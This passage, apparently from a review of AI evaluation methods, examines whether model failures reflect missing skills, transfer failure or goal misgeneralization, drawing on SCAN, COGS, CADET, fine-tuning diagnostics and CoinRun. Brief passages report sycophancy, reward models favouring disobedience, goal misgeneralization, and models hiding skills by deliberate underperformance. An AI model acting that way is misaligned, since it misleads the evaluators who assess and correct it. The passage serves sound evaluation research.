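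In another test, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every combination. The networks did very badly on commands like "jump twice". A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked this ability.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up by Lake, Baroni and a colleague criticised the original findings. It instead tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and the networks still failed.

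Kim and Linzen (2020) studied the same question in English in *COGS*. Their networks translated sentences into a logical notation that represents meaning. Accuracy was 96 to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35% on new combinations of familiar words and structures.

### Do the training examples settle the answer?

A model can also fail because its training data did not determine the right answer. If no example contained the word "eleven", neither the addition model nor any other learner could work out what it stands for.

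Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) turned this into a formal requirement in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They treat a task as a tree of small functions, each applied to the results of the functions below it. Training data are *fair* if a learner that only records each function's output for each input would learn the task perfectly. The data must therefore show every function applied to every input it could receive, along with the result of each step.

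Their smallest example has eight sentences, such as "if true, then not false". Each sentence contains either "not" or a dummy word that changes nothing. Four sentences are enough for fair training:

| Training sentence | "Not" or the dummy word receives | "If … then" receives |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then (dummy) false | false | true, false |
| If true, then not false | false | true, true |
| If false, then not true | true | false, false |
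| If false, then (dummy) true | true | false, true |

A learner can now work out the other four, such as "if true, then not true". Without the second row, the data would never show what "if … then" gives for two true values.

By this standard, SCAN's "jump" test isn't fair, because no training command shows what "twice" does to jumping. A person would still get it right by assuming that "jump" works like "run" and "walk". The networks evidently didn't assume this, which makes them different from people but doesn't show that they failed to learn something the training data contained.

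Geiger and colleagues also built a much harder fair task, in which a network judges whether one artificial sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They supplied the correct answers for the intermediate phrases during training. Four standard networks scored between 47 and 54% on new sentences, while two networks whose structure mirrored the task's tree scored 80 and 90%. Missing data can't explain the standard networks' failures. They had learned how single words relate to each other, but not how to combine those relations across longer phrases.

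This check is hard to apply to a modern language model, because nobody can list every step that its training text demonstrated.

### Points lost to notation

COGS had a different problem. Its notation labels each thing in a sentence with a number based on its position, so the cake in "Mia ate a cake" is x_3. Any other numbers would work as long as they were consistent, but the scoring program marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the expected string.

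Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, changed the notation without changing any meanings. Some test sentences use a name, such as "Paula", that appeared only by itself in the training data. On one group of these sentences, deleting the useless prefix "x _" from every label raised a small transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1%.

Other COGS sentences nest clauses more deeply than any in training, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted". Deeper nesting makes a sentence longer, so the answer needs position numbers that never appeared in training. Wu, Manning and Potts joined existing training examples end to end, which introduced the higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Models trained on this data beat the best published results on the deeply nested sentences, so most of the earlier failure came from length.

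The hardest sentences were ones like "The cake on the plate burned", where "on the plate" describes the subject. In training, such phrases described only the object of a verb, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and published models scored about zero when they described the subject. Moving some objects to the front of their sentences and inserting "um" in places, which shifts the position numbers, raised the transformer's score from 0 to 20.5%. Wu, Manning and Potts add that this test may not be fair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because a learner that sees these phrases only with objects could reasonably conclude that they don't go with subjects.

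The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, uses random numbers and accepts any consistent relabelling. On the subject phrases, transformers averaged 4.5% and an older type of network averaged 13.4%, so the original notation had hidden some ability, but the models still did badly without it. The notation had also helped them elsewhere, since accuracy fell once the numbers no longer followed word order.

### The compositionality gap

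SCAN and COGS compare scores on different sets of questions. A more direct approach is to test the parts and the whole on the same question. Press and colleagues did this with GPT-3 models in 2022 and named the result the *compositionality gap*, the share of composite questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly. If $A$ and $B$ mean that the model gets the first and second step right when asked separately, and $C$ that it gets the whole question right, then

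$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{P(A, B, C)}{P(A, B)}$$

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. One of their tasks is to give the birth year of a book's author. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the model first has to name the author (John Boyne) from the title, and then give his birth year (1971) from his name. In the composite question, it sees only the title and has to give the year.

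Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, although it didn't shrink between the versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models trained to reason before answering had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for V3.

A model can sometimes answer a composite question without combining its steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a small Llama model while it answered such questions correctly. They found the English opposite partway through the computation when the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, but no trace of the director when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. The model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. A model that tries this shortcut on a film it knows less well may fail even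 if it could answer each step separately.

A model may also fail to identify that a task needs two steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studied models that had to infer a composite task from examples, and found that success depended heavily on recognising the composition and matching each skill to the right step.

### Two skills at 90% and a score of 50%

Suppose the addition model reads number words correctly 90% of the time and adds digits correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both parts right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of worded sums. But it answers only 50% of worded sums correctly. Out of 100 sums, it therefore fails at least 31 of the 81 where it gets both parts right, a gap of at least 31/81 ≈ 38%. The gap is larger if some of the 50 correct answers were on sums where it got a part wrong.

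Errors are often correlated, since a long number is harder both to read and to add. If the model's scores on the two parts are $a$ and $b$, the share of questions on which it gets both right can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ P(A,B)\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

If a model scores 90% on each of two parts, it gets both right on 80 to 90% of the sums, so correlation between its errors can't explain a score of 50% on the whole task. If it scores 60% on each part, the range is much wider, from 20 to 60%. Multiplying the two scores, which assumes the errors are independent, gives 36%, so a model that scored exactly 36% on the whole task would seem to combine its skills perfectly. But if it failed both parts on the same sums, it would get both parts right on 60 sums out of 100 and still get the whole task wrong on at least 24 of those 60, or 40%. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by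 recording which sums the model gets right, instead of multiplying averages.

A model can look worse at combining skills than it is if the combined test uses harder problems than the tests of the separate parts. Perhaps the 90% for addition came from easy sums, while the worded test is full of sums that require carrying, which the model gets right only 60% of the time. The prediction is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, so a score of 50% is close to the expected score. Testing the parts on the same numbers as the whole removes this problem.

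Even then, a model that combines its skills perfectly well can have a gap above zero. Suppose it makes random errors on one attempt in ten at each step, whatever the sum. After passing both parts once, it will still make an error on the composite question 19% of the time. Asking each question several times would show whether the errors recur on particular sums. The same problems arise when evaluators predict an AI agent's score on a long job from its scores on the sub-tasks.

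If 50% is still too low after all these checks, the model has trouble doing both steps together. It may misread "twenty" inside a sum, or read it correctly and then add incorrectly. To find out which, an evaluator can do one of the steps for the model.

### Supplying the answers to sub-tasks

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, do this systematically for models that handle images and video as well as text. Their Google DeepMind benchmark, CADET, has 10 composite tasks divided into 46 sub-tasks, with more than 33,000 questions. For each task they draw a graph with arrows from each sub-task to those that need its result. To add up the dice in a picture, for example, a model has to find the dice, identify the top face of each, count its dots, and add the counts.

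Before asking about a sub-task, Hu and colleagues can put answers to its *prerequisites*, the sub-tasks it depends on, into the prompt. This gives three scores:

- *Natural capability* is accuracy with no answers supplied.
- *Intrinsic capability* is accuracy with correct answers to all the prerequisites.
- *Resilience capability* is accuracy with wrong answers to all of them.

The wrong answers are plausible. If the right number is 5, the wrong one is between 3 and 7. Averaged over 12 models, the scores on sub-tasks with prerequisites were:

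| Kind of sub-task | Natural | Intrinsic | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as identifying objects | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial, such as judging distance | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal, such as putting events in order | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive, such as counting or finding causes | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Giving the models correct prerequisites removed more than half of their errors on cognitive tasks and raised these tasks from last place to second. An evaluator who saw only the natural scores would have concluded that the models were worst at reasoning. Most of the errors on spatial and temporal tasks remained, so they are more likely to involve a real weakness at the task itself.

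Hu and colleagues also measure how much each prerequisite matters. Let $p_{\text{all}}$ be the model's accuracy on the final question with every prerequisite supplied, $p_{\text{all but }i}$ its accuracy when only prerequisite $i$ is left out, $p_i$ its accuracy with only $i$ supplied, and $p_0$ its accuracy with none. The main versions of their *necessity* and *sufficiency* scores are

$$N_i = \frac{p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{all but }i}}{p_{\text{all}}}, \qquad S_i = \frac{p_i - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

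with negative values set to zero. Necessity is the share of successes lost by leaving one answer out, and sufficiency is the share of failures repaired by supplying that answer alone. In one task, a model has to put images from several cameras in chronological order. Supplying only the answers about camera viewpoint raised its accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, a sufficiency of 0.38/0.73, or about 0.52.

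The effect of leaving out an answer can differ widely from the effect of supplying it alone. In a task about counting musical notes, leaving out one perceptual answer while supplying the others eliminated at most 16% of successes, because the others largely made up for it. Supplying only that answer fixed more than half of the failures.

Across the benchmark, supplying the most useful prerequisite gave 84% of the benefit of supplying them all. This was rarely the prerequisite on which the model scored lowest. In tasks with about five prerequisites, the most useful one gave 76% of the full benefit, while the lowest-scoring one gave only 36%. A model may be bad at a prerequisite that hardly affects the final answer, or other errors may still make the answer wrong. So an evaluator who tests each prerequisite separately and blames the one with the lowest score will often pick the wrong one.

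### Does a supplied answer give away the plan?

When Hu and colleagues supply an answer, they also supply its question. The list of questions shows the model which steps to take, so a higher score might come from this plan rather than from the answers.

As a check, two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, received the questions without answers. Their average accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Adding the answers as text raised it to 0.71, and also marking objects and paths on the images raised it to 0.74. The questions therefore account for 5 of the 18 percentage points gained from text. On cognitive tasks, questions alone added at most 6 points, compared with 26 for questions with answers.

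The plan does seem to help a little, which may explain why ten of the twelve models in the table did better on cognitive tasks when given *wrong* answers than when given none. The wrong answers came with the same list of questions, and a number close to the right one may also help somewhat.

But the answer to a step can reveal more of the plan than the question does. Once a model is given the number of dots on the top faces (3, 5 and 2), it only has to add them. It no longer has to keep track of which count belongs to which die, or use the result of one step in the next. In the most extreme case, a maze task, every step had the same answer as the final question, so Hu and colleagues left the answers out and marked the path so far on the image.

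The rise from 0.41 to 0.72 therefore shows that the last step was often not the obstacle, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the earlier skills. A model might count the dots correctly when asked separately but fail to do so when working out the total. Supplying the count would help that model just as much as one that can't count dots at all. To tell these cases apart, a test could supply the model's own answers to the separate questions. If they helped as much as the correct answers, the model already had the earlier skills.

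Errors that remain after the model is given everything are also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues do not claim that their graphs are complete, so a model may lack a skill that no sub-task covers, as with the missing step in the Alice controls.

### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, remove the need for planning by giving the model the whole plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model gets the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to carry out the plan.

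All but the two smallest models tested this way were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best, Qwen3 32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If it had kept getting 99% of steps right, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

The model's accuracy fell over the task, partly because of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the models saw, the more they made at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, they were less accurate than at the start, so length also lowered accuracy. Multiplying the first-step accuracy by itself, as in the Tower of Hanoi estimate, therefore overestimates how well models like these do on long tasks.

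Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. In a version of the test that gives a model many words at once, DeepSeek's V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1 completed more than 100 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks should not count as evidence that a model can't reason. They apply this to *The Illusion of Thinking* because the models there followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. Their interpretation is plausible, but a model can begin a puzzle correctly without knowing how to finish it. Their own experiment provides stronger evidence, because the models had the entire plan and were much more accurate at looking up and adding when they did each alone. The models could not keep a total correct over many turns. An evaluator would call this a capability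 deficit if they count keeping the total as a skill, and a transfer failure if they count only looking up and adding.

### Practising the parts and practising the whole

Another way to make sure a model has the parts is to train it on them. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and taught Qwen2.5 7B each skill separately, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It then tested the model on problems that need both skills.

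The separate skills improved, in some cases greatly. Accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose by almost 70 points from 13%. On most of the combined problems, accuracy rose by 6 points or less, and it didn't rise at all on those combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Sun and colleagues conclude that models that master two skills often can't combine them.

For some pairs, the model had not mastered both. Training raised pattern matching only from 6% to 22%, which limits any problem that depends on it. The combined problems may also need something extra. In one of the paper's examples, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of

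$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1 = (x^3-1)(x^2+1) \quad\text{and}\quad x^4-3x^2-4 = (x^2-4)(x^2+1)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots, so a model that looked for real roots shared by both polynomials would find none. To solve the problem, a model has to use the fact that polynomials can share factors as whole numbers do, and neither kind of training problem shows this.

In the two cases where scores on combined problems improved most, by 7.5 and 15 points, Sun and colleagues replaced one or both of the trained skills with similar ones. The gains shrank, and often vanished when both skills were replaced. So practising the right skills helps with problems that combine them, at least sometimes.

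In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) chose tasks whose parts are easier to specify. In a single-step problem, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3. In a composite problem, it has to make a series of insertions and deletions, and is scored only on the final list. They trained one copy of Qwen3 4B on single-step problems and another on composite problems, for the same number of training steps.

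Training one copy of a model on single steps improved its performance on single steps but gave little or no improvement on composite problems, which combine several operations. Training another copy on composite problems improved both. Two other models showed the same pattern. The second copy also got more practice at the individual operations, but this can't explain the result on the hardest task, where a model has to work along separate branches and merge the results. On that task, the model was nearly perfect on single steps even before either kind of training. The copy trained on single steps still dropped to almost zero on the composite problems as they got longer. The copy trained on composite problems did much better, though it also got worse with length.

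This is stronger evidence of a failure to combine than OMEGA's, because the parts were intact and the researchers knew exactly what those parts were. It also shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine parts if the model practises doing so. He and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues in which models trained this way learned to apply one text operation to the result of another.

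The parts still matter, because a model that has them needs less data to learn composite tasks. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models first trained on worked examples of separate skills with models first trained on the same number of worked examples of composite tasks. After reinforcement learning on composite tasks, the models that had started with separate skills did better at every amount of initial training. Once they had those skills, they started to generalize with less than 10% of the composite data.

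## What does further training reveal about the cause of a failure?

An evaluator can also investigate a failure by *fine-tuning* the model, or training it a little further on examples like the ones it got wrong. Suppose fine-tuning the addition model on 20 worded sums raises its score from 15% to 95%. By Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning standard, the model was probably already capable of worded sums. If its score is still 15% after 20,000 examples, it probably lacked something it needed for the task and had trouble learning it.

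Both inferences can be wrong. Training on 20 examples might teach the model a shortcut that happens to work on the test, and training on 20,000 might fail because the developer chose poor settings.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a procedure. Researchers at the time were building *challenge sets*, altered versions of ordinary tests that people still found easy but networks did not. A low score could mean that the network was weak or that its training data lacked variety. Liu and colleagues gave each network a small dose of challenge examples, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a pathogen, and then repeated both tests. They distinguish three outcomes:

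| Outcome | Challenge test | Original test | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Stays low | Stays high | The network has a weakness that some exposure doesn't fix |
| 3 | May or may not rise | Falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has a quirk that the other lacks |

They found all three. In most of their tests, a network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One challenge set added "and true is true" to the second sentence, and another added "and false is not true". Neither phrase changes the answer. A network called ESIM needed only 100 challenge examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, to close over 90% of the gap on both sets. Evidently it could already judge the sentences, and the extra words had caused its errors.

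Fine-tuning barely helped with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter, so the problem went beyond failing to recognise the misspellings.

The third outcome came from questions about quantities, such as whether someone with 350 pounds of cement has less than 750. After training on 100 examples, ESIM closed the whole gap, but its score on the original test fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that simple patterns in the questions could explain the recovery, so it doesn't prove that ESIM already had a hidden skill at arithmetic, even though 100 examples are unlikely to teach a network arithmetic. In 35% of the questions, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and for 95% of those the expected answer was "neutral", meaning that the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true. Three rules of this kind were enough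 to score above 80%.

A reading test whose designers had added a misleading sentence to the end of every passage had a similar flaw. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of one network's gap, probably by teaching it to ignore the last sentence, but lowered the network's score on ordinary passages by 7%. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for questions about tables. Training a newer network on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its scores on altered questions and lowered them on the originals.

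Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could adapt, which doesn't establish whether it had the skill beforehand. If the network improves after a little further training, the cause may have been a transfer failure, but it could also have been a missing skill that is easy to learn. If the network still fails, that is better evidence of a missing skill, although a hard skill may take more training to learn.

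### How much could the model have got right?

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) used fine-tuning to estimate the best score a model could have achieved on an unfamiliar test. It studied *reward models*, which developers use to grade other models' answers. Each reward model saw an instruction with two responses and had to pick the one that followed the instruction better, so guessing would score 50%. Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in 2023, and the rest from smaller models of the same period. All are far weaker than today's leading models.

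For each distribution shift, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on a *source* dataset, such as Python programming problems. They fine-tuned another on up to 650 examples from the *target*, such as questions about US history. Both copies then took the target test. Call the first copy's accuracy $S$ and the second's $T$. A third score, $Z$, comes from the model before any fine-tuning, when it simply picks the response that it finds more probable as a piece of text. The two measures are

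$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S-Z}{T}$$

*Elicitation* is the share of a model's ability that it actually uses, where $T$ is the estimate of that ability. *Differential elicitation* counts only what the source training added.

Suppose a reward model learns to judge answers to sums written in digits and is then tested on sums written in words. It scores 72% on the test, a copy trained on worded sums scores 90%, and the untuned model scores 54%. Elicitation is 72/90 = 80%, and differential elicitation is (72 − 54)/90 = 20%. The model fell 28 points short of a perfect score. Even the copy trained on worded sums fell 10 points short, which suggests that 10 of the 28 points reflect a capability deficit. The remaining 18 points are the gap between the model and that copy, which suggests a generalization failure.

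Elicitation can look high even when a model has learned nothing, because guessing gets some answers right. In this example, a model that guessed would have an elicitation of 50/90, or 56%. The reward model covered 22 of the 40 points between the guessing score and the ceiling, or 55%. The ratio also assumes that the second copy would correctly answer every question that the first copy did, which may not hold if the first copy got some of them right by luck.

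### Sixty-nine distribution shifts

Clymer and colleagues tested 69 shifts, many of them *extreme* shifts, which changed the subject, the difficulty, the language or the style of the instructions. LLaMA-30B did well on the extreme shifts, with an average elicitation of about 85%. For instance, after training on Python problems, it judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Its elicitation was 87%, which implies a ceiling of about 97% accuracy.

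The remaining shifts tested for specific misgeneralizations. In one, the instructions offered the responder $100 to disobey, and the reward model often rated the disobedient response higher. Other shifts tested for human misconceptions or for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Average elicitation on these shifts was 53%, about the same as guessing.

Missing skills explain little of this. The ceiling was close to 100% on most tests. The source-trained models' accuracy hardly correlated with the ceiling, but its correlation with the untuned model's accuracy was 0.7. Source-trained LLaMA-30B chose the correct response 66% of the time on average, but the untuned model's preferred response 70% of the time. Clymer and colleagues conclude that it had learned to favour responses resembling internet text rather than to judge whether they followed the instructions, which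 is closer to goal misgeneralization than to a lack of skill.

The same preference may explain much of the success on extreme shifts, where the more probable response was usually the correct one. Differential elicitation there averaged only 7%, so the untuned model would already have reached about 78% elicitation. An evaluator who saw only the tuned model's 85% could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model to follow instructions in general.

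The 15 hardest shifts form a benchmark called GENIES. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved a differential elicitation of 4% on it, and the best method, which uses the model's internal activity, achieved 12%. A model that reached its ceiling on every test would achieve 48%.

### When the ceiling is too high

These conclusions depend on $T$ measuring what the model could already do, but training on the target can teach it new skills. One target test had puzzles about seven materials of unknown density, with clues such as "F is denser than G". After fine-tuning, the much smaller LLaMA-7B scored 99% on the hard version. Clymer and colleagues find this suspicious because the puzzles are simple enough that training could have taught the model a procedure just for them. If it did, the ceiling is too high and the elicitation score is too low, so a capability deficit looks like a generalization failure.

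Fine-tuning was limited to 650 examples to distinguish it from ordinary training. But ESIM needed only 100 examples to learn its shortcut about quantities, so a model could still learn something new within that limit.

A model may also learn a cue in the test. In the sycophancy datasets, the correct answers always went with particular prompts, so a model could learn to recognise the prompts without learning to resist flattery. Clymer and colleagues therefore measured the ceiling on versions of such datasets that left these prompts out.

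The number of examples a model needs can also be misleading. In another experiment, replacing just 6 of 650 source examples with target ones completely changed the result for most of the shifts tested. So few examples seem more likely to have redirected an existing skill than to have taught a new one, though on a sycophancy test they could have taught the cue.

The model adapted much more slowly to a shift in which the better response was always the shorter one in the source data but always the longer one in the target data. It still preferred short responses even when 10% of its training examples came from the target data. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised these exceptions before unlearning its rule about length. Slow recovery can therefore occur because a learned preference is hard to train away, even when the model isn't missing a skill.

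### Did training teach Llama to solve the Alice problem?

Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on problems about Alice's brothers and sisters, mixed with ordinary instructions. Before this, it solved almost none of the Alice problems. Afterwards it was right nearly every time on most of the four problem types, and it also did well when Bob took Alice's place. It still did badly on problems that mention both Alice and Bob. In one of these, Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (7, including Bob).

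If the training had merely drawn out the skill of counting an easily overlooked sibling, the model should have counted Bob. It more likely learned something tied to the wording of the original problem. The training data also included the four families used in the test, so some of the model's success may have come from memorizing them.

However, Llama may have failed on the version with both siblings simply because that version is harder. Claude 3 Opus also did badly on it, despite solving about half of the original problems. Claude 3 Opus came out before anyone had published the Alice problem, so it can't have trained on it. If the version with both siblings is harder, Llama could have a real but limited skill, whether it gained that skill from its training or already had it.

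Llama's wrong answers would help narrow down the cause of its failure. An answer of 6 would mean it was still leaving someone out, while an answer of 4 would suggest it had learned to add one but added it to the wrong number.

Another clue is whether the model ever solved the problem before training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes a model more reliable at something it could already do, and "creation" for training that lets it do something it couldn't do before. A higher score alone doesn't show which happened. Llama's near-zero initial score doesn't rule out elicitation, because these tests used a low temperature, which can keep a correct but less likely answer from appearing.

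### Checking what the training taught

A *learning curve*, which shows the score after different amounts of training, is more informative than a single final score. The invented figures below compare two versions of the addition model with an untrained copy. One version has learned the number words but doesn't use them in sums, and the other has never learned them.

| Worded sums in training | Knows the number words | Doesn't know them | Untrained copy |
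|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 96% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 70% |

An evaluator who tested only after 1,000 examples would see almost no difference between the version with a transfer failure and the one with a capability deficit, but the difference is obvious after 10 examples. The untrained copy learns almost nothing from 1,000 sums, so the version that didn't know the number words must have already had some other skill, presumably addition.

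A steep curve can still come from a shortcut, as it did with ESIM. To rule this out, the evaluator needs test questions that a model using the shortcut would get wrong. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) extends Liu and colleagues' method in this direction by controlling how the training and test examples differ. It generates many variations of each sentence from templates, then holds some kinds of variation out of training so that they appear only in the test.

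The most useful questions to hold back from training are those that need information the training examples don't contain. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the addition model on worded sums that never include "twelve". If the model can then solve "twelve plus six", it must have learned the word before fine-tuning, because the other words can't show that "twelve" means 12. If it fails, the developer can ask it what "twelve" means. A correct answer would show that the model has learned the word but still doesn't use it in a sum.

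Before training, the evaluator should also look for cues that reveal the answers. Two simple checks are whether a few crude rules are enough to pass the test, as they were for the questions about quantities, and whether one answer is much more common than the rest. Liu and colleagues mention a challenge set in which every answer was "contradiction", so a network could score 100% by learning to always give that answer. Its score on the original test would then fall sharply, which is a good reason to repeat that test after fine-tuning.

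If the score doesn't improve, the evaluator should try another training method before concluding that the model lacks the skill. Clymer and colleagues compared seven methods for each ceiling. The usual method, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, gave the best result on 81% of the target datasets. On the rest, using only that method would have underestimated what the model could do.

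### Changing which behaviour appears

Fine-tuning can raise or lower a score without adding or removing a skill. Barzdukas and colleagues built their two characters, Alice and Bob (no relation to the siblings), to demonstrate this. They describe the model as a mixture of *policies*, one for each character:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that character $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the weight $w_i$ is how often the model responds as that character. After the model had learned to imitate both characters, each weight was about one half.

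In a simplified mathematical version, training with rewards changes only the weights. Each weight depends on a number $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and training changes that number at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the character's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. Characters that earn more than the average gain weight at the expense of those that earn less, until only the highest earners remain. A character's behaviour outside the training tasks has no effect on its weight.

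In the experiment, rewarding correct answers under label A selected Alice, who refuses under label B, and rewarding them under label B selected Bob, who refuses under label A. Either way, one score rose and the other collapsed, as in Liu and colleagues' third outcome, even though the two datasets contain the same questions and so don't conflict. A fall on the original test therefore doesn't prove that the datasets conflict or that the model has lost a skill.

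An evaluator could check whether the model still has the skill by starting its answer with "I am Bob" and letting it continue. If the model then answers correctly under label B again, the later training changed which character appears but left Bob's abilities intact. Barzdukas and colleagues used this technique during the first stage of training to confirm that the model had learned both characters.

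Another of their experiments used years as labels. Three characters had cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each answered questions labelled up to its cutoff and refused later ones. At first the model mostly behaved like the character with the 2024 cutoff. Training on questions labelled 2025 raised its score for 2025, and then training on questions labelled 2026 raised its score for 2026, but its score for 2027 stayed at zero. All the questions came from the same set and only the label changed, but an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model had to learn the task again every year.

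The setup is artificial, but the two-character result held in four models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. The evidence for ordinary models is mixed. Barzdukas and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning may mostly make existing reasoning more frequent. In experiments with composite problems by He and colleagues, however, the training seems to have taught models to combine steps. An evaluator therefore can't assume either explanation in advance.

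A model can also hide a skill by deliberately underperforming. If it keeps doing so during fine-tuning, even a long training run may not reveal the skill.

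## How do experiments show that a skill survived but the goal was wrong?

To demonstrate goal misgeneralization, an experiment has to show that a model's skills still work in the new setting and that the model uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Most of the evidence comes from simple video games, where researchers can watch every move and change one feature of a level at a time.

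### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiment in CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier. The agent starts at the left of a two-dimensional level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still competently reached the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

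They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels, and counted two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end. In goal misgeneralization, it reached the end but missed the coin. The large improvement at 2%, mentioned earlier, was a drop in goal misgeneralization, which fell further when more levels had random coins. They counted capability failures on levels like those in training, so that count doesn't show whether the agent's skills survived when the coin moved. The agent's continued success at reaching the end of the test levels is better evidence that they did.

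In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a capability failure. When they changed the contrast of the image the agent sees, the agent no longer played competently. This is probably a transfer failure, since the agent can play the same game when the image looks normal.

Collecting a coin in the middle of a level takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end, but the agent also has to recognise the coin. An agent that always found the coin by going right may never have learned to do this. To check, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that, so it had at least some tendency to go for it. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their own agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. Those agents may have been unable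 to recognise coins, in which case they had a capability deficit as well as a wrong goal.

The improvement at 2% doesn't rule this out. Langosco and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels, enough for an agent to learn what a coin looks like. A more informative test would take an agent that had already finished training and measure how quickly it adapted to moved coins.

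### Finding out which goal the agent learned

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent whose goal is to move right behaves just like one whose goal is to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which fits the goal of moving right.

The agent has two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not clearly change when a coin was in view. An evaluator who looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, so inspecting the internals of even this small network could have led to the wrong conclusion about the goal.

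Another of their games gives better evidence that the agent had the skill it needed. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It opened chests in both settings, so it evidently had that skill.

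The same agent also made a different kind of mistake. The game shows the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those displayed keys. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the game than a wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether behaviour is directed at a goal at all. They compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a level. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as a *device* $d$ that follows a fixed set of reactions to what it observes. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the candidate goals or devices:

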